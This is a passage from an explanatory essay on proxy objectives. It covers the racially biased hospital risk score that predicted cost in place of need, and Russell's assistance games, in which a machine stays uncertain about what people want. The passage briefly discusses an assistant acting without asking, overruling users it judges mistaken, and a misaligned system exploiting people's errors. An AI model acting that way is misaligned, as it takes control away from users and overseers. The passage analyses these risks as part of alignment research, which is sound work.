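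2. **What does the record leave out?** A valuable thing outside the objective is most at risk when it competes with something inside it for attention, money or time.
3. **Who produces the label, and why?** A curious reader produces a click, and a rater who may be in a hurry produces a rating. Their reasons affect what the label means.
4. **What can the system influence?** It may be able to change its users, its future data or the test that measures it.
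5. **How hard will it search?** A proxy that works well for choosing among ten options may fail among a million.
6. **Who would notice a failure?** Someone needs evidence that the objective doesn't already include.

### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that gives each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. The product predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and used this as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

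The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

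The software's records included what health systems had spent on each patient, but untreated illness added nothing to that figure. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can easily see a doctor and costs $10,000 a year to treat, while the other can't and costs $6,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will give the first patient a higher score.

The label came from a health system in which Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Predicting cost more accurately could make the problem worse. For example, if the program learned that people who live far from a clinic cost less, it would lower their scores, although living far away doesn't make them healthier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a program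 identifies.

The software could also influence its future data. A patient with a high score gets extra care, which may change their later costs, and a later version of the program might learn from those costs. But ordinary use of a biased label was enough to cause harm, even though the software did no extensive search and only ranked the patients a health system already had.

The failure was also hard to notice. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study but 17.7% of those getting extra help, so a simple count would have suggested that the programme was reaching them. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared scores with a separate measure of health.

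Doctors could not easily find the fault because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. That model had a different fault, poor accuracy. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, but no single doctor could see this pattern.

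Some tests for bias would also miss a fault in the label. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a later study of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), compares predicted with observed costs for each racial group. This is a sensible way to check whether a model predicts cost fairly, but it can't show whether cost is a fair measure of need, because the observed costs contain the same bias.

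According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that changing the label to a more direct measure of medical need made the selection both more accurate and fairer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected algorithm with much fairer and more accurate predictions, and that they warned that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. However, industry estimates suggest that health systems apply this type of software to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

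A more direct measure of illness is still a proxy. A count of diagnoses, for example, will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Designers also have to decide whether the programme is for the sickest patients, those who would benefit most from extra care, or those whose treatment would save the most money, since these may not be the same people.

### Machines that stay uncertain about the objective

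Russell's alternative to a fixed objective is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want. The mathematical form of this idea is called an assistance game. In the game, a human and a machine both try to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible preferences and updates them as it sees what the human does. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human can respond to the machine, for example by teaching it or giving it orders.

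Such a machine can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a personal assistant program is about to cancel a subscription that its user seems to have forgotten. It estimates a 90% chance that cancelling would leave the user 10 points better off and a 10% chance that it would leave them 20 points worse off. The table shows the average result of each option, ignoring the small nuisance to the user of being asked.

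| What the program does | If the user always decides correctly | If the user decides wrongly one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels without asking | 7 | 7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Asks first | 9 | 6.8 |

If the user always decides correctly, asking is better because it prevents harmful cancellations. A program certain that the user would benefit would gain nothing by asking. This is Russell's main argument for uncertainty. Today's chatbot training mostly lacks this advantage because it treats the reward model's scores as the true objective.

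The right-hand column shows the main objection. The program does better on average by ignoring a user who often makes mistakes, so it needs an accurate estimate of how often the user is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it can't learn this from the user's behaviour alone. Asking people to explain themselves doesn't fully solve the problem, since what they say is also behaviour. The program will overrule people when they are right if its estimate is too high, and will treat their mistakes as wishes if it is too low.

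Russell accepts that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences, and says machines will have to take account of how people actually think. Designers then have to specify how people err instead of what they want, which can be much easier. In chess, we can show that a move was a mistake because we know the player wanted to win. Mistakes are harder to identify in a feed, because people disagree about whether spending an hour on gossip is a mistake.

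Gorman and Armstrong add that learning how people err can itself be dangerous, because a system with the wrong objective can use that knowledge to exploit them. They expect developers to refine their assumptions by trial and error, and until that work is finished, the machine's objective will not fully match people's aims. This mismatch matters less for a program that can only suggest cancelling subscriptions than for one that can act without permission.

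Uncertainty about the objective also doesn't determine how to weigh competing preferences. Russell lists decisions that affect several people among the unsolved problems. If two members of a household want different things from the same assistant, it could learn both sets of preferences perfectly and still need a rule for whose should count more.
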